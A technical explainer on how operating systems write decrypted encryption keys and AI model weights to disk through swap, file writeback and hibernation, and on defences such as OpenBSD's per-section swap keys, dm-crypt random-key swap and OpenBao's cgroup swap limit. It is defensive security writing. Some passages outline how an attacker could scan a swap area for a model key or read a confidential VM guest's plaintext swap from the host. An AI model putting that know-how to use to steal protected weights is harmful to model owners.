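# Swap, Hibernation Images and the Page Cache: How Decrypted Keys and Model Weights Reach Disk

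## How memory contents reach a disk

A computer holds the data it is working on in memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and stores files on a disk so that they remain. Operating systems constantly move data between the two, not only when a user saves a file. When memory runs short, the system moves some of the data in memory to a reserved area of disk called swap. When a program changes a file, the system keeps the change in memory and writes it to disk later. When a machine hibernates, the system writes a copy of memory to disk, cuts the power, and reads the copy back at the next start.

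Most of the time this is harmless. It becomes a problem when memory holds something that a program decrypted only to use it, such as a password, an encryption key or the weights of an AI model (the numbers it learned in training). The owner encrypted the file so that nobody could read it from the disk, but the operating system may then write the decrypted version to the same disk. In *Encrypting Virtual Memory*, Provos (2000) searched the swap partitions of several machines at his research centre and found login passwords, pass phrases, email messages and cryptographic keys. He noted that a swap partition can retain such data for months or even years, depending on how people use the machine.

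### One encrypted model

Some companies already run their trained models on hardware that belongs to someone else without letting the hardware's owner see the weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a vendor's page about its own customers, names Dell and SpaceXAI as protecting proprietary weights this way.

The usual tool is a confidential VM. A virtual machine (VM), or guest, is a computer simulated in software. It runs on a physical machine, the host, under a control program called the hypervisor. Ordinarily the host can read everything in the guest's memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts that memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). In a process called attestation, the hardware also signs a report of the software that the guest started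 with, so a remote user can check what is running before trusting it.

Whether the guest receives the model key depends on that check. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps. The model's owner encrypts the weights, builds the guest's software, and deposits the key with a key server, along with a policy on who may have it. The hardware operator then starts the guest. A verifier sends the guest a fresh random number, and the guest returns signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software. The evidence is tied to that number so that nobody can replay an old answer. If the evidence fits the policy, the key server sends the key to the guest over a secure channel, and the guest begins to read the model.

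*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, adds a precaution for sending the model key. The guest creates a short-lived key pair and includes the public key in its signed report. The key server encrypts the model key with that public key, so only the guest can decrypt the reply, even though the host carries it. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage because they are useless without the model key.

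By the time the model responds to its first prompt, the guest's memory holds much more than one key and one set of weights.

In Intel's tutorial for a workload of this kind, the guest uses an RSA private key to recover a wrapping key, uses the wrapping key to decrypt the key that the server sent, and uses that key to decrypt the model. Someone who had recorded the right messages could therefore recover the model key from either of the earlier keys. Before decrypting anything, the cipher also expands its key into a key schedule, a table of derived keys that, as Provos notes, usually takes more room than the key. With AES, the standard cipher, the whole table amounts to another copy of the key, because anyone who has it can work back to the key.

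Designs differ in how much key material they let into the guest. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a file format that encrypts each tensor (a block of weights) under its own key and wraps all of those keys under one master key. Its loader fetches the master key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the wrapping key stays on the key server, which unwraps the data key and returns only that.

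Loading encrypted weights also creates extra copies in memory. The CryptoTensors loader reads the encrypted tensor into one buffer, decrypts it into a second, and copies the result into a third to pass to Python, so two of the three hold plaintext. It then keeps the decrypted tensor in memory to avoid decrypting it again. Zhu and colleagues measured a peak of nearly 900 MiB for a tensor of about 300 MiB. For a whole model of 32 billion parameters, loading into PyTorch peaked at 185,507 MiB, against 61,886 MiB for the same model unencrypted. A server with plenty of memory for the unencrypted model may therefore run short while loading the encrypted one and start moving pages to swap.

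The weights then have to reach the GPU. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) traces the start-up of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and describes a step that transfers the weights from checkpoint files to GPU memory. On some systems the transfer goes through staging buffers in main memory, which creates another copy (*UMLoad*, 2026). A confidential VM has to pass the data through bounce buffers, which are memory it shares with the host. In one version of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the guest encrypts the weights again before they leave the VM.

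### Pages, and what the kernel does with them

Whether any of these copies can reach a disk depends on the kind of memory that holds it. This section uses Linux terms, and other systems work similarly.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, manages memory in pages. The size depends on the processor; 4,096 bytes is the usual figure. Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* distinguishes pages by what lies behind them:

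- An anonymous page has no file behind it. A program's heap and stack consist of anonymous pages. If the kernel wants the memory back, it has to put the contents somewhere, and the only place is swap.
- A file-backed page holds part of a file. The kernel keeps such pages in the page cache, so that a second read of the same file need not go to the disk.
- A dirty page is one that a program has changed since the kernel last wrote it to storage. A clean file-backed page is the easy case, since the kernel can drop it and read the file again later.

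Model weights can sit in file-backed or anonymous memory, usually depending on how the loading code was written. *The Ingestion Tax* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of loading an unencrypted model. A program can map the file, so that the kernel presents it as if it were memory and the weights are clean file-backed pages. The standard loading functions of PyTorch and MLX, two common frameworks, instead copy the weights into anonymous memory that the framework owns, so two copies exist at once.

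Si and colleagues wanted speed and considered the second copy a waste of bandwidth and space. If the model is encrypted, the second copy also matters for secrecy. The mapped file then holds only ciphertext, so unless the loader saves the plaintext as a new file, it must keep it in anonymous memory. When memory runs short, the kernel can drop the ciphertext without writing anything, but it can free the plaintext only by writing it to swap.

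### Three routes to the disk

The first route is reclaim, the kernel's way of freeing memory. When free memory falls to a threshold called the low watermark, the kernel wakes a background process, kswapd, which looks for pages it can free. It drops pages whose contents exist elsewhere and writes others to disk. If free memory falls further, to the min watermark, the next program that requests memory has to wait until the kernel has freed enough. The kernel doesn't notify a program when it removes that program's pages, and the program may not be the one that caused the shortage. For example, a backup job can cause the kernel to write a model server's key to disk. The only sign is a short delay when the server next accesses that page and the kernel reads it back.

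A program can use the mlock system call to request that given pages stay in physical memory. Few programs do this for all their sensitive data, for reasons Provos listed in 2000. Developers have to identify which parts of memory hold secrets and rewrite the program to lock them, which may be impossible for old software. Locked pages also leave less physical memory for everything else. His remedy was to encrypt swap with random keys that exist only in memory.

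The second route is writeback, which begins when a program writes to a file. The kernel puts the data in the page cache, marks the pages dirty, and writes them to the storage device later. The program normally continues as soon as the data is in the cache, and it is not notified when the data becomes permanent unless it requests a flush and waits for it. Writeback can expose an encrypted model if a loader decrypts the weights into a temporary file, perhaps because the inference program expects to open an ordinary file. This can happen without a memory shortage, and disabling swap does not prevent it.

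A person or a power-management rule starts the third route, hibernation. On Linux, writing the word "disk" to the control file /sys/power/state triggers it. According to *System Sleep States* (Wysocki, 2017), the kernel then stops all activity, takes a snapshot of memory, writes this hibernation image to persistent storage, and powers the machine down. At the next start, a fresh kernel looks for the image, loads it, and overwrites itself with the contents. Programs stop before the kernel takes the snapshot, so they have no chance to wipe a key first unless another service warns them in time.

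Locking memory does not keep its contents out of a hibernation image. The Linux kernel document *Swap suspend* explains that even if an application has kept its sensitive data out of swap, hibernation must write that data to swap because the machine could not resume without it. If the machine does not need swap again after it resumes, the data can remain on disk "virtually forever", and an intruder may find it weeks later. Servers may hibernate too, and the same document gives the example of one whose backup battery has 30 seconds left.

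The table sets the copies from the previous pages against these routes.

| Copy in memory | Kind of page | How it can reach a disk |
|---|---|---|
| Private key, wrapping key, model key, key schedule | Anonymous | Swap; hibernation image |
| Encrypted weights as read from the file | File-backed, clean | Already there, as ciphertext |
| Decrypted weights in the loader and the framework | Anonymous | Swap; hibernation image |
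| Decrypted weights saved as a new file | File-backed, dirty | Writeback; hibernation image if still in memory |
| Buffers in use for a transfer to a device | Pinned in memory during the transfer | Hibernation image |

### Three readers of the disk

Plaintext on a disk is a leak only if someone unauthorized can read it. The trusted boundary contains the hardware and software allowed to see plaintext. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* states that any component of a model server that can access the plaintext weights must be inside this boundary. Whether a disk counts as inside depends on who might read it, and three readers come up repeatedly.

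One possible reader is a thief or second-hand buyer who has only the drive. The machine is off, its memory is empty, and any key that existed only in memory is gone. The trusted boundary is the running machine, and the drive leaves it when someone carries it out of the building. Full-disk encryption works well against this reader as long as the key is not also on the drive.

Another is an administrator of the live machine, or an intruder who has gained the same powers. Drive encryption does little here, because the running system decrypts the drive for anyone with sufficient rights. Provos made this point about swap files on encrypted file systems, which the root user, who has full rights on a Unix machine, can read. Root can usually read the memory of running programs as well, but swap may also hold pages from a program that ended last month, and an intruder who arrives today can read those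 too. Provos therefore aimed to make old data unreadable to someone who breaks in later, and did not claim to protect data that a program is currently using.

The third reader is the host of a confidential VM. The boundary runs through a single physical machine, with the guest inside the boundary and the host, its administrators and its disks outside. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao) treats the host as a possible attacker with full control over the data that passes between the guest and any device the host manages. The guest's virtual disk is one of these devices.

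Memory encryption does not extend to swap. The processor encrypts the guest's memory against the host but decrypts it for the guest's own kernel, which could not run otherwise. When that kernel moves a page to swap, it reads plaintext and writes plaintext to the host's disk unless the guest encrypts the page first. The host can read any unencrypted page from its own disk without attacking the guest.

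Attestation does not necessarily prevent this either. The verifier compares the guest's software with reference values that the model's owner approved. If the approved image has unencrypted swap enabled, the evidence matches and the key server releases the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists "an attacker pulling unencrypted weights off disk" among the threats that its design covers. That is true of the model file, which arrives encrypted, but it is true of swap only if whoever built the guest's image disabled or encrypted swap.

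### A leaked key and leaked weights

A key and a set of weights differ so much in size that the same leak has quite different consequences for them.

A 256-bit key takes 32 bytes, or 1/128 of a 4,096-byte page. For model weights, Kabakibo and colleagues give the usual rule of 2 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes 140 GB, or about 34 million pages. An 8 GB swap area has room for just under two million pages, so it could hold at most 5.7% of the model.

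A thief could probably not do much with 5.7%, because a language model passes its input through every layer in turn and the thief would have only scattered pieces of some layers. The pieces are also small. Even in Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model whose internal width Kabakibo and colleagues give as 4,096, one row of a square weight matrix fills two pages. A page in swap also carries no label showing which matrix it came from. The risk is somewhat greater if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the thief might then match the fragments against the public weights, work out where they belong, and learn part of what the owner changed.

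The 5.7% limit applies only to that swap area. Writeback puts a decrypted model file on disk complete and in order, and hibernation can come close to that. By default, Linux limits the hibernation image to around two fifths of memory, or roughly 205 GB on a machine with 512 GB. All 140 GB of weights could fit in that image if the swap area is large enough to hold it.

A small swap area does not protect the key, because an attacker needs only the one page that holds it. An 8 GB area has about two million pages and about eight billion positions at which a 32-byte key could begin, and an attacker can try them all. Provos's figures for a 1990s processor come to about 680 cycles to set up a 128-bit AES key and encrypt one block. At that rate, one 3 GHz core would try every position in half an hour. Using a 256-bit key and checking each result would take longer, but hardly more than a day. In the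 CryptoTensors format, the attacker can check each key against an authentication tag in the file's header, which matches only the right key.

Some leaked keys expose more of a model than others. A CryptoTensors file for a model of 32 billion parameters contains 707 tensors. A leaked data key decrypts only one of them, but the master key decrypts all 707 because the header contains every data key in wrapped form. If a format encrypts the whole model under a single data key, leaking that key exposes the whole model.

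An attacker who recovers the key also needs the encrypted file, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against relying on this as a defence. Their threat model assumes that the attacker controls the storage holding the encrypted weights, and they warn that attackers may steal ciphertext now and keep it until they find a way to decrypt it, such as a key left on an old swap partition. Changing the key after the theft does not help, because the old key still decrypts the stolen copy. Someone who copied the encrypted file years ago could therefore decrypt the model after buying a used drive that contains the key.

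## Encrypted swap, from OpenBSD to Linux

Provos's remedy was to encrypt swap with volatile keys, and he built it into OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system. Linux and NetBSD, a system related to OpenBSD, now offer simpler versions.

The secrets Provos found on the swap partitions he searched included his own login password, older passwords he had not used for months, and his pass phrase for PGP, an email encryption program. He also found keys from ssh-agent, which keeps a user's decrypted login keys in memory so that the user need not type a pass phrase for every connection. A model server may likewise decrypt its key once and then leave the page of memory that holds it untouched for weeks, and the kernel prefers to swap out pages that no program has used recently.

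### One key for every half megabyte

Provos required that the key to a page in swap disappear within a fixed time, tR, after a program had finished with the page. He also required that only the pager, the part of the kernel that moves pages to and from swap, be able to decrypt swapped pages. Ideally tR would be zero, so that a program's data became unreadable the moment it exited. A separate key for every page would achieve this, but 256 MB of swap would then need 1 MB of keys, and his test machine had only 128 MB of memory.

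As a compromise, he divided the swap area into sections of 512 KB, or 128 pages, and gave each section its own volatile key. It works like this:

1. The kernel chooses a page to swap out and a place for it on the disk. If that section has no key yet, the kernel generates a random 128-bit key and sets a reference counter to zero.
2. The kernel encrypts the page, adds one to the counter, records in a bitmap that this place on the disk holds ciphertext, and writes the page.
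3. When a program next accesses the page, the kernel reads it back, checks the bitmap and decrypts it.
4. When nothing needs the copy on disk any longer, for instance because the program has exited, the kernel subtracts one from the counter.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the kernel deletes the key. The ciphertext stays on the disk, but nobody can decrypt it.

The keys sit in a part of kernel memory that never goes to swap.

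Provos's cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time. He used it in cipher-block chaining mode, which mixes each block with the encrypted block before it so that repeated data inside a page does not produce repeated ciphertext. The first block has no predecessor, so it needs a starting value, called the initialisation vector. If every page had the same vector, identical pages in a section would look identical on the disk. Provos therefore took the 64-bit number of the disk block, appended its bitwise complement, and encrypted the result. He encrypted it because neighbouring block numbers differ in only a few bits, and a published attack exploited such small differences. The OpenBSD source file for this code, *uvm_swap_encrypt.c* (Provos, 1999), still worked this way in a version from March 2021.

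The vector depends only on the key and the position, so writing the same page twice to the same place under the same key produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can copy the disk repeatedly, such as the host of a confidential VM, could therefore tell whether a page had changed, but a thief with a single copy could not. The scheme also does not detect tampering.

A larger weakness is that the 128 pages in a section share a key, which lasts until none of them is in use. When Provos recorded how long pages stayed in swap during a desktop session, most stayed only a few minutes, but one long-lived page is enough to preserve the key. Suppose a model server exits and leaves 127 dead pages in a section, and the last page belongs to a logging program that runs until the next restart. The counter stays at one, so the key survives and can still decrypt everything the model server left there.

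Provos designed a remedy in which the kernel would start a timer on a section's key when the first page in that section became free. After tR, it would re-encrypt the remaining live pages under a new key and delete the old one. A section never holds more than 128 pages, so the work would be limited. He built the framework for expiry but not the re-encryption, so he could promise only that no key would last longer than the machine's uptime. The 2021 version of his source file has functions to create, use and delete keys, but none to re-encrypt a section.

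### What it cost

Swap encryption used little memory. The keys for 256 MB of swap took 14 KB, or 28 bytes per section, including the counter and the expiry time. The bitmap takes another 8 KB, according to a comment in *uvm_swap.c* (Green, 1995), the file that manages swap in OpenBSD. In November 2024, that file still assigned one key per half megabyte.

The choice of cipher mattered more. OpenBSD's commit history shows that Provos began with Blowfish in December 1999. Blowfish's key schedule takes over 4 KB and is slow to compute, so it suits a system that changes keys whenever it moves between sections poorly. In May 2000, in the same commit that introduced the sections, he switched to Rijndael, which later became AES. On a Pentium Pro, Rijndael needed 305 cycles to prepare a key for encryption and 374 to encrypt a block. A page has 256 blocks, so even with a new key for every page, the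 average was 375 cycles per block.

Provos measured throughput on a 333 MHz Celeron. The kernel encrypted a page in 0.44 milliseconds, or 8.9 MB per second, slightly faster than the disk's write speed of 7.5 MB per second. A test program that filled 200 MB of memory and read it back took about 14% longer with encryption. When the program only wrote, it took 26% to 36% longer.

He attributed the larger figure to the need for extra memory rather than to the cipher. The kernel can decrypt a page in place because no program can use the page until it is ready. When encrypting, it needs a second page to hold the ciphertext, because a program may still access the original after the kernel has swapped it out. Memory is already short at that point, so the kernel has to swap more to get the second page.

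The effect on a real program depended on how hard the machine was swapping. Provos enlarged and rotated an image with ImageMagick, an image-processing program:

| Magnification | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 49 s | 49 s |
| 2.35 | 145 s | 147 s |
| 2.40 | 169 s | 180 s |
| 2.50 | 179 s | 276 s |

He considered the overhead tolerable, although the last row shows a 54% increase. OpenBSD's developers have kept working on the memory problem. The 2024 code reserves one small group of pages for swapping when no other memory is free. Version 7.9, released in May 2026, raises this to 32 groups, according to OpenBSD's list of changes, so that the kernel can encrypt pages without allocating memory while it is trying to free some.

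Disks have since become much faster, and Provos's software cipher would badly slow writes to a current solid-state drive. At 375 cycles per block, a 3 GHz core would encrypt about 128 MB per second, while the drive can write several gigabytes per second. Encrypted swap remains practical because most processors now have special instructions for AES, which let one core encrypt roughly a gigabyte per second or more.

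People often defended the slowdown on other grounds. When Maynor (2001), in *encrypted swap*, asked the Linux kernel mailing list whether anyone had thought about the performance hit, one person replied that disks were thousands of times slower than memory, so nobody would notice a little more delay on a machine that was already swapping. Solid-state drives have weakened that argument, because people now expect a machine that swaps to remain usable.

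### Encrypting or zeroing

Provos gave several reasons against the simpler defence of overwriting each page on the disk with zeros once it is no longer needed. Zeroing adds a disk write for every freed page, and since most pages stay in swap for only minutes, the kernel would often zero a location just before writing something else there. An attacker can also prevent zeroing by taking the disk or cutting the power, whereas a volatile key is lost when the power is cut. Magnetic disks can also retain traces of overwritten data, so zeroing might not be enough even if it finishes.

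In 2001 someone on a NetBSD mailing list suggested zeroing the whole swap area at shutdown, which would be easier and use less processor time. Provos (2001) replied with a pointer to the paper and added that the choice depends on the adversary. Zeroing might have been enough against someone who buys a retired machine that always shut down cleanly, but it does not protect a server that crashes or that a thief unplugs.

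Speed is less of an objection to overwriting on a solid-state drive, which has no disk arm to move, but overwriting is also less reliable there as a way to delete data. These drives normally write new data to a different physical location and erase the old one later, so writing zeros can leave the original page on the chips. Destroying the key avoids this problem because any copies of the ciphertext left on the drive can no longer be decrypted.

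His point about power loss needs qualifying, because memory does not go blank at once. In the Linux discussion of 2001, Eric Biederman reported the first single-bit errors about a second after refresh stopped, which implies that most bits lasted longer. David Christensen had pressed the reset button on machines and found their memory intact. Ted Unangst answered that encrypted swap was for a different threat, an intruder who reaches a switched-off machine at night or over a weekend. He added that anyone can read a disk, and that memory decays much faster. An attacker who wants a volatile key from memory still has to reach the machine while it is running or very soon afterwards, whereas plaintext in swap can be read years later.

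### Swap on an encrypted disk

Provos also rejected putting swap on an ordinary encrypted file system. Such a file system needs a permanent key so that its owner can read the files later, and that key can also decrypt old swap data.

Many Linux machines today keep swap inside a fully encrypted disk, under a permanent key. If the pass phrase leaks three years later, or a court orders the owner to hand it over, every old page that the kernel has not overwritten becomes readable. A volatile key no longer exists by then, so it can't be leaked or handed over. This argument doesn't depend on hardware speed and is as good now as it was in 2000. The main reason to accept a permanent key is hibernation, since a machine cannot resume from an image whose key was lost when the power went off.

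### One key from boot to shutdown

Linux users who want a volatile key usually rely on dm-crypt, the kernel's layer for encrypting disks and partitions. It creates a virtual device on top of the real one and encrypts whatever the kernel writes to the virtual device before it reaches the disk. The file /etc/crypttab lists the devices to set up at each boot.

One such file appears in *Does not use encrypted swap when using GPT partitioning*, an Ubuntu bug report on Launchpad. The file's entry for the swap partition gives /dev/urandom, the kernel's source of random numbers, where a key file would normally go. At every boot, the setup program reads a new random key from /dev/urandom, uses it to open the partition, and formats the result as swap, without saving the key to a file.

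*Implement swap encryption* (riastradh, 2020) added swap encryption to the NetBSD kernel, using a design between Linux's and OpenBSD's. The kernel encrypts the pages itself, as in OpenBSD, but uses a single 256-bit key for each swap device. The table compares key lifetimes for an 8 GB swap area.

| Arrangement | Keys | When a key disappears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 16,384 | When its 512 KB section holds no live pages, or at power-off |
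| NetBSD | 1 | When the administrator removes the swap device, or at power-off |
| Linux, dm-crypt with a random key | 1 | When the administrator closes the encrypted device, or at power-off |
| Swap inside an encrypted disk | 1 | When someone destroys the key of the whole disk |

All four protect the data on a drive stolen from a machine that is off, but they differ in what an intruder on a running server can read. A Linux server that uses a single random key and has been up for a year can decrypt every page it swapped out in that year and has not overwritten. Root can read all of those pages through the virtual device without finding the key, which fails Provos's requirement that only the pager should be able to decrypt. On OpenBSD, root reads only ciphertext from the swap partition and would have to extract the keys from kernel memory, where many no longer exist.

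Sections like Provos's would take little memory today, since the keys for 8 GB of swap, at 28 bytes each, would fit in 448 KB. Without per-section keys, an administrator can still limit the damage by hand after retiring a model server. They can turn swap off, which brings the live pages back into memory, then close the encrypted device and reopen it with a new random key. The machine needs enough free memory to hold those pages in the meantime.

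### Swap that was meant to be encrypted

For some years Ubuntu set up random-key swap automatically when a user chose to encrypt their home directory. The installer ran ecryptfs-setup-swap, a script included with eCryptfs, the software that encrypted the directory, to convert an ordinary swap partition into an encrypted one. On some machines, however, the kernel kept swapping in plaintext.

Hicks (2016) explained the cause in *CVE Requests*. Since version 211, systemd, the program that starts the other services on most Linux machines, has automatically activated any swap partition it finds on a disk that uses GPT, the newer partition table format. A "no-auto" flag on the partition prevents this, but the script did not set it.

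The log in the Launchpad report, from a laptop in April 2015, shows that systemd activated 4 GB of plain swap on the partition /dev/sda3. The encryption setup then tried to open the same partition and failed. Encryption was configured to begin 1,024 sectors into the partition, which left the old swap header intact at the start, so the partition still worked as plain swap. A developer pointed out in Launchpad's *Prompted for cryptoswap passphrase when using GPT partitioning* that upstart, Ubuntu's previous start-up program, did not search for swap partitions. The same configuration had therefore worked until Ubuntu changed to systemd.

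The only visible symptom was a request at boot for a passphrase that nobody had set. If the user pressed Enter, the machine ran normally but with its swap in plaintext. The bug report's original title mentioned only the prompt, and the reporter added later that the machine was never using encrypted swap.

The fix made the script set the flag, and an update corrected machines that already had the problem. But the script still left the flag unset for partitions on NVMe and MMC storage, because it did not handle their different form of name, such as /dev/nvme0n1p3 instead of /dev/sda3. Hicks's changelog for *ecryptfs-utils 111-0ubuntu1.1* (2016) describes the correction, with another repair for existing installations. The two flaws received the vulnerability identifiers CVE-2015-8946 and CVE-2016-6224 in July 2016, 15 months after the first report.

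Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-6224* (2016) gives the second flaw a low severity of 3.3 out of 10. System76, a company that sells Linux computers, marked the same bug as critical in Launchpad's *ecryptfs-setup-swap leaves swap unencrypted with GPT partitioning + NVMe/MMC drives*. The low score is based on an attacker who has an account on the machine and learns only a little. For a server with a model key in memory, System76's rating seems more accurate, unless the server had locked the key's page with mlock. The updates did not erase plaintext already on the disk. After the next restart, the kernel wrote ciphertext to the same partition only where it needed space, so older plaintext could remain in the rest of it.

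Other configurations failed in similar ways. Launchpad's *installer in LVM mode sets up broken encrypted swap* concerns machines that use LVM, a system for dividing disks into flexible volumes. A developer concluded that the installer had almost certainly set up one volume as both plain and encrypted swap, and that the encrypted setup failed because the volume was already in use as plain swap. In Launchpad's *Encrypted swap no longer mounted at bootup*, the configuration referred to a partition identifier that did not exist. The machine therefore had no swap, which was inconvenient but prevented secrets from reaching the disk through swap.

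An administrator who checked only /etc/crypttab would have missed all of this, because the file listed swap as encrypted. The command "swapon -s" lists the devices the kernel is using for swap. In the test instructions for the first fix, the expected device is /dev/dm-0, a dm-crypt device, instead of /dev/sda3. But LVM volumes have names of the same form, and in the LVM case the unencrypted swap was called /dev/dm-1, so the administrator also has to check what kind of device the name refers to.

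### Compressed swap in memory

Linux has two features that compress pages and keep them in memory, which reduces how much reaches the disk. Neither encrypts anything.

With zram, the kernel creates a virtual disk in memory and uses it as swap. Wu (2026) notes in *mm/zram* that its swap slots correspond to compressed pages, not disk sectors. zram writes nothing to a drive unless an administrator gives it a backing device and turns on writeback. It can then move pages that have been idle for a long time or that compress badly to that device, where they are readable unless the device is encrypted.

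zswap works as a cache in front of an ordinary swap device. The kernel compresses a page and puts it into a pool in memory. When the pool reaches its limit, the kernel takes out the pages that have gone unused longest, decompresses them and writes them to the device. A page that doesn't compress well may go straight to the device. Model weights probably fall into this group more often than most data, because many of their bits look almost random. A page that holds a key and little else compresses well and may stay in the pool for a long time, but it too can reach the disk when the pool fills up. A machine with zswap therefore needs an encrypted swap device as much as one without it.

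Kernel developers are trying to separate zswap from the disk. Every anonymous page that the kernel swaps out currently takes up a slot in a real swap device, even if its contents stay in zswap's pool, as Patchew's *Virtual Swap Space* explains. A July 2026 proposal on the Linux kernel mailing list, *mm, swap*, would allow a swap file with a 4 KB header and no space for data. The change is meant to save disk space, but it would also help with secrecy because the kernel could not write pages to that device. In the same month, Rhodes and Green (2026) proposed in *PM* to encrypt hibernation images and leave ordinary swap as it is.

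### Who gets encrypted swap by default

OpenBSD shipped Provos's code as an option users had to turn on. It became the default on 26 March 2005, according to a participant in Levy's *encrypted swap roundup* (2005), a mailing-list discussion.

NetBSD took longer. In *NetBSD Problem Report #47136*, Campbell (2012) complained that encrypting swap was too hard, even though the operator has no keys to manage and should need only one setting. In 2020, riastradh added that setting, remarking "Shoulda done this decades ago!", and turned it on by default in 2021 (riastradh, 2021, *CVS commit*).

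Turning on encryption while NetBSD is running affects only pages that the kernel writes to swap afterward. Pages already in swap stay in plaintext, and the kernel does not count them, according to NetBSD's *Re* (2020), a message about the new setting. An administrator can remove the swap devices and add them again, which forces the kernel to encrypt live pages when it next writes them. The old plaintext may still remain on the disk, because the kernel may write the encrypted pages somewhere else. In March 2026, a developer quoted in NetBSD (2026) suggested fixing the setting for each device when the administrator adds it, so that no device would hold a mixture of ciphertext and plaintext. But turning on encryption would then have no effect on a device already in use until the administrator removed it and added it again.

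macOS also encrypts its swap files by default. Linux has no common default. Fedora has used zram since 2020 and normally sets up no swap on disk. The Ubuntu and Debian installers generally leave swap in plaintext unless the user chooses to encrypt the whole disk, and that puts swap under the kind of permanent key that Provos advised against.

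## Locking keys in memory: Vault and OpenBao

Encrypted swap works only if the administrator has set it up correctly. A program can instead keep its own memory out of swap by locking it with mlock. HashiCorp Vault, a server that stores passwords and encryption keys for other programs, locked all of its memory for years. OpenBao, a fork of Vault, removed memory locking in 2024, and HashiCorp now advises anyone who uses Vault's built-in storage not to lock memory.

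### The rules of mlock

A program calls mlock with an address and a length. According to the Linux manual page *mlock(2)*, the kernel locks every page that contains any part of that range. It brings those pages into physical memory before the call returns and keeps them there until the program unlocks them. A 32-byte key therefore takes a whole page of locked memory, or two if it crosses a page boundary.

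A related call, mlockall, locks all the memory a program has mapped, including its code, heap, stack, shared libraries and memory-mapped files. The MCL_CURRENT flag locks what the program has already mapped, and MCL_FUTURE locks whatever it maps later.

Linux limits how much memory an ordinary process may lock (RLIMIT_MEMLOCK). The default was 64 KB until Linux 5.16 raised it to 8 MB in 2022. A process with the CAP_IPC_LOCK privilege has no limit. If an ordinary process tries to lock more than its limit, mlock returns an error. If the process has used MCL_FUTURE, later requests for memory may fail, and the kernel may crash the process when its stack cannot grow.

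A program can also lose a lock without noticing, because a single unlock releases a page no matter how many times the program has locked it. Suppose two libraries each lock a key, and both keys are on the same page. When one library unlocks its key, the other key can go to swap.

Child processes cause a similar problem, because fork gives the child the same memory contents as its parent but not the locks. At first the two processes share physical pages, and a shared page stays in memory as long as either process has it locked. When one of them writes to a shared page, the kernel gives that process its own copy. If the parent then overwrites its key with zeros, the zeros go to the new page, and the child keeps the original page, which still holds the key and is no longer locked. A program can avoid this by marking the memory with MADV_WIPEONFORK, which gives the child zeros instead.

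### Why Vault locked everything

Vault encrypts the data it stores and sends, but it needs sensitive data in memory to function, as HashiCorp's *Production hardening* explains. That data includes the key to Vault's own storage, so swapping a single page that contains the key to disk could expose every secret in that storage.

Locking only the page with that key would not have been enough, because Vault is a Go program. In C, a programmer can put a key in one place and lock it. Go's runtime copies a stack when it has to grow, and ordinary operations such as extending an array of bytes often make copies too, so a programmer can't keep track of every copy. OpenBao's *mlock removal*, the proposal that led OpenBao to drop the lock, explains that the lock stays with the original data, but it attributes the copying to the garbage collector. That is not quite right, since Go's current collector doesn't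 move objects on the heap.

Vault's developers therefore used mlockall with both flags, which covered every copy in the process. They also made Vault refuse to start if the call failed. Elizabeth (2016), in *disable_mlock option*, posted the error she got when running Vault in a container. The options listed in the message were to enable mlock on the system or to set disable_mlock in Vault's configuration.

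This worked well while Vault kept its data in an external database. HashiCorp later added Integrated Storage, which keeps the data in a file on Vault's own machine. Its database library, BoltDB, maps the whole file into memory. Normally the kernel would read pages from the file as Vault needed them and drop them when memory ran short. But MCL_FUTURE applies to mapped files too, so the kernel loads the entire database as soon as Vault maps it and can't drop any of it. If the database is larger than the machine's memory, the kernel has to kill Vault, and possibly other programs.

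Locking all of that memory does not improve secrecy. Vault encrypts its data before BoltDB stores it, and the kernel does not need to write the pages to swap because they are already backed by a file. HashiCorp's *Vault configuration parameters* strongly recommends disabling mlock with Integrated Storage, and disabling swap to protect the rest of Vault's memory.

### OpenBao removes the lock

OpenBao's developers forked Vault after HashiCorp replaced its open-source licence in 2023. They removed all the external storage options, leaving Integrated Storage as the only one suitable for production. This made memory locking inadvisable in every production configuration, but it was still on by default. Administrators had to learn this from documentation that the proposal calls unclear.

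The developers considered several ways to keep mlock. They could lock each page only when OpenBao first used it, and modify bbolt, BoltDB's successor, to unlock the database right after mapping it. The bbolt change needed one extra line of code, but bbolt's maintainers did not want it, so OpenBao would have had to maintain its own version of bbolt. They could also move storage into a separate process, which mlock would not affect. They chose to remove mlock first and move storage later. They also agreed to research a separate area of memory for secrets, so that OpenBao could lock only that area.

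OpenBao (2024) lists the removal among the changes in version 2.0.0, released that July. The replacement is the line `MemorySwapMax=0` in the service file that comes with the source code. On most Linux systems, systemd runs each service in a control group, or cgroup, a set of processes with shared resource limits. This line sets the group's swap limit to zero, so the kernel keeps all the group's anonymous pages in memory.

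The swap limit has several advantages over mlockall. It covers child processes, which stay in the group unless something moves them. OpenBao needs no special privilege to benefit from it. The kernel can also still drop pages of the database and of OpenBao's large program file from memory and read them again later.

This protection is in the service file rather than the program, so an administrator who starts OpenBao by hand has to set the limit separately. For Docker containers, OpenBao recommends the flag --memory-swappiness=0, which works only with the older version of cgroups. On a machine with the current version, Docker discards the flag with a warning, so the administrator needs to set the container's memory limit and its combined limit for memory and swap to the same value.

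RamNode's *Secrets Management*, a hosting company's guide to installing OpenBao, still tells readers to set `disable_mlock` to false to keep secrets out of swap. OpenBao's developers made that setting obsolete in version 2.0.0, so a reader who relied on it alone would have no protection against secrets being swapped to disk.

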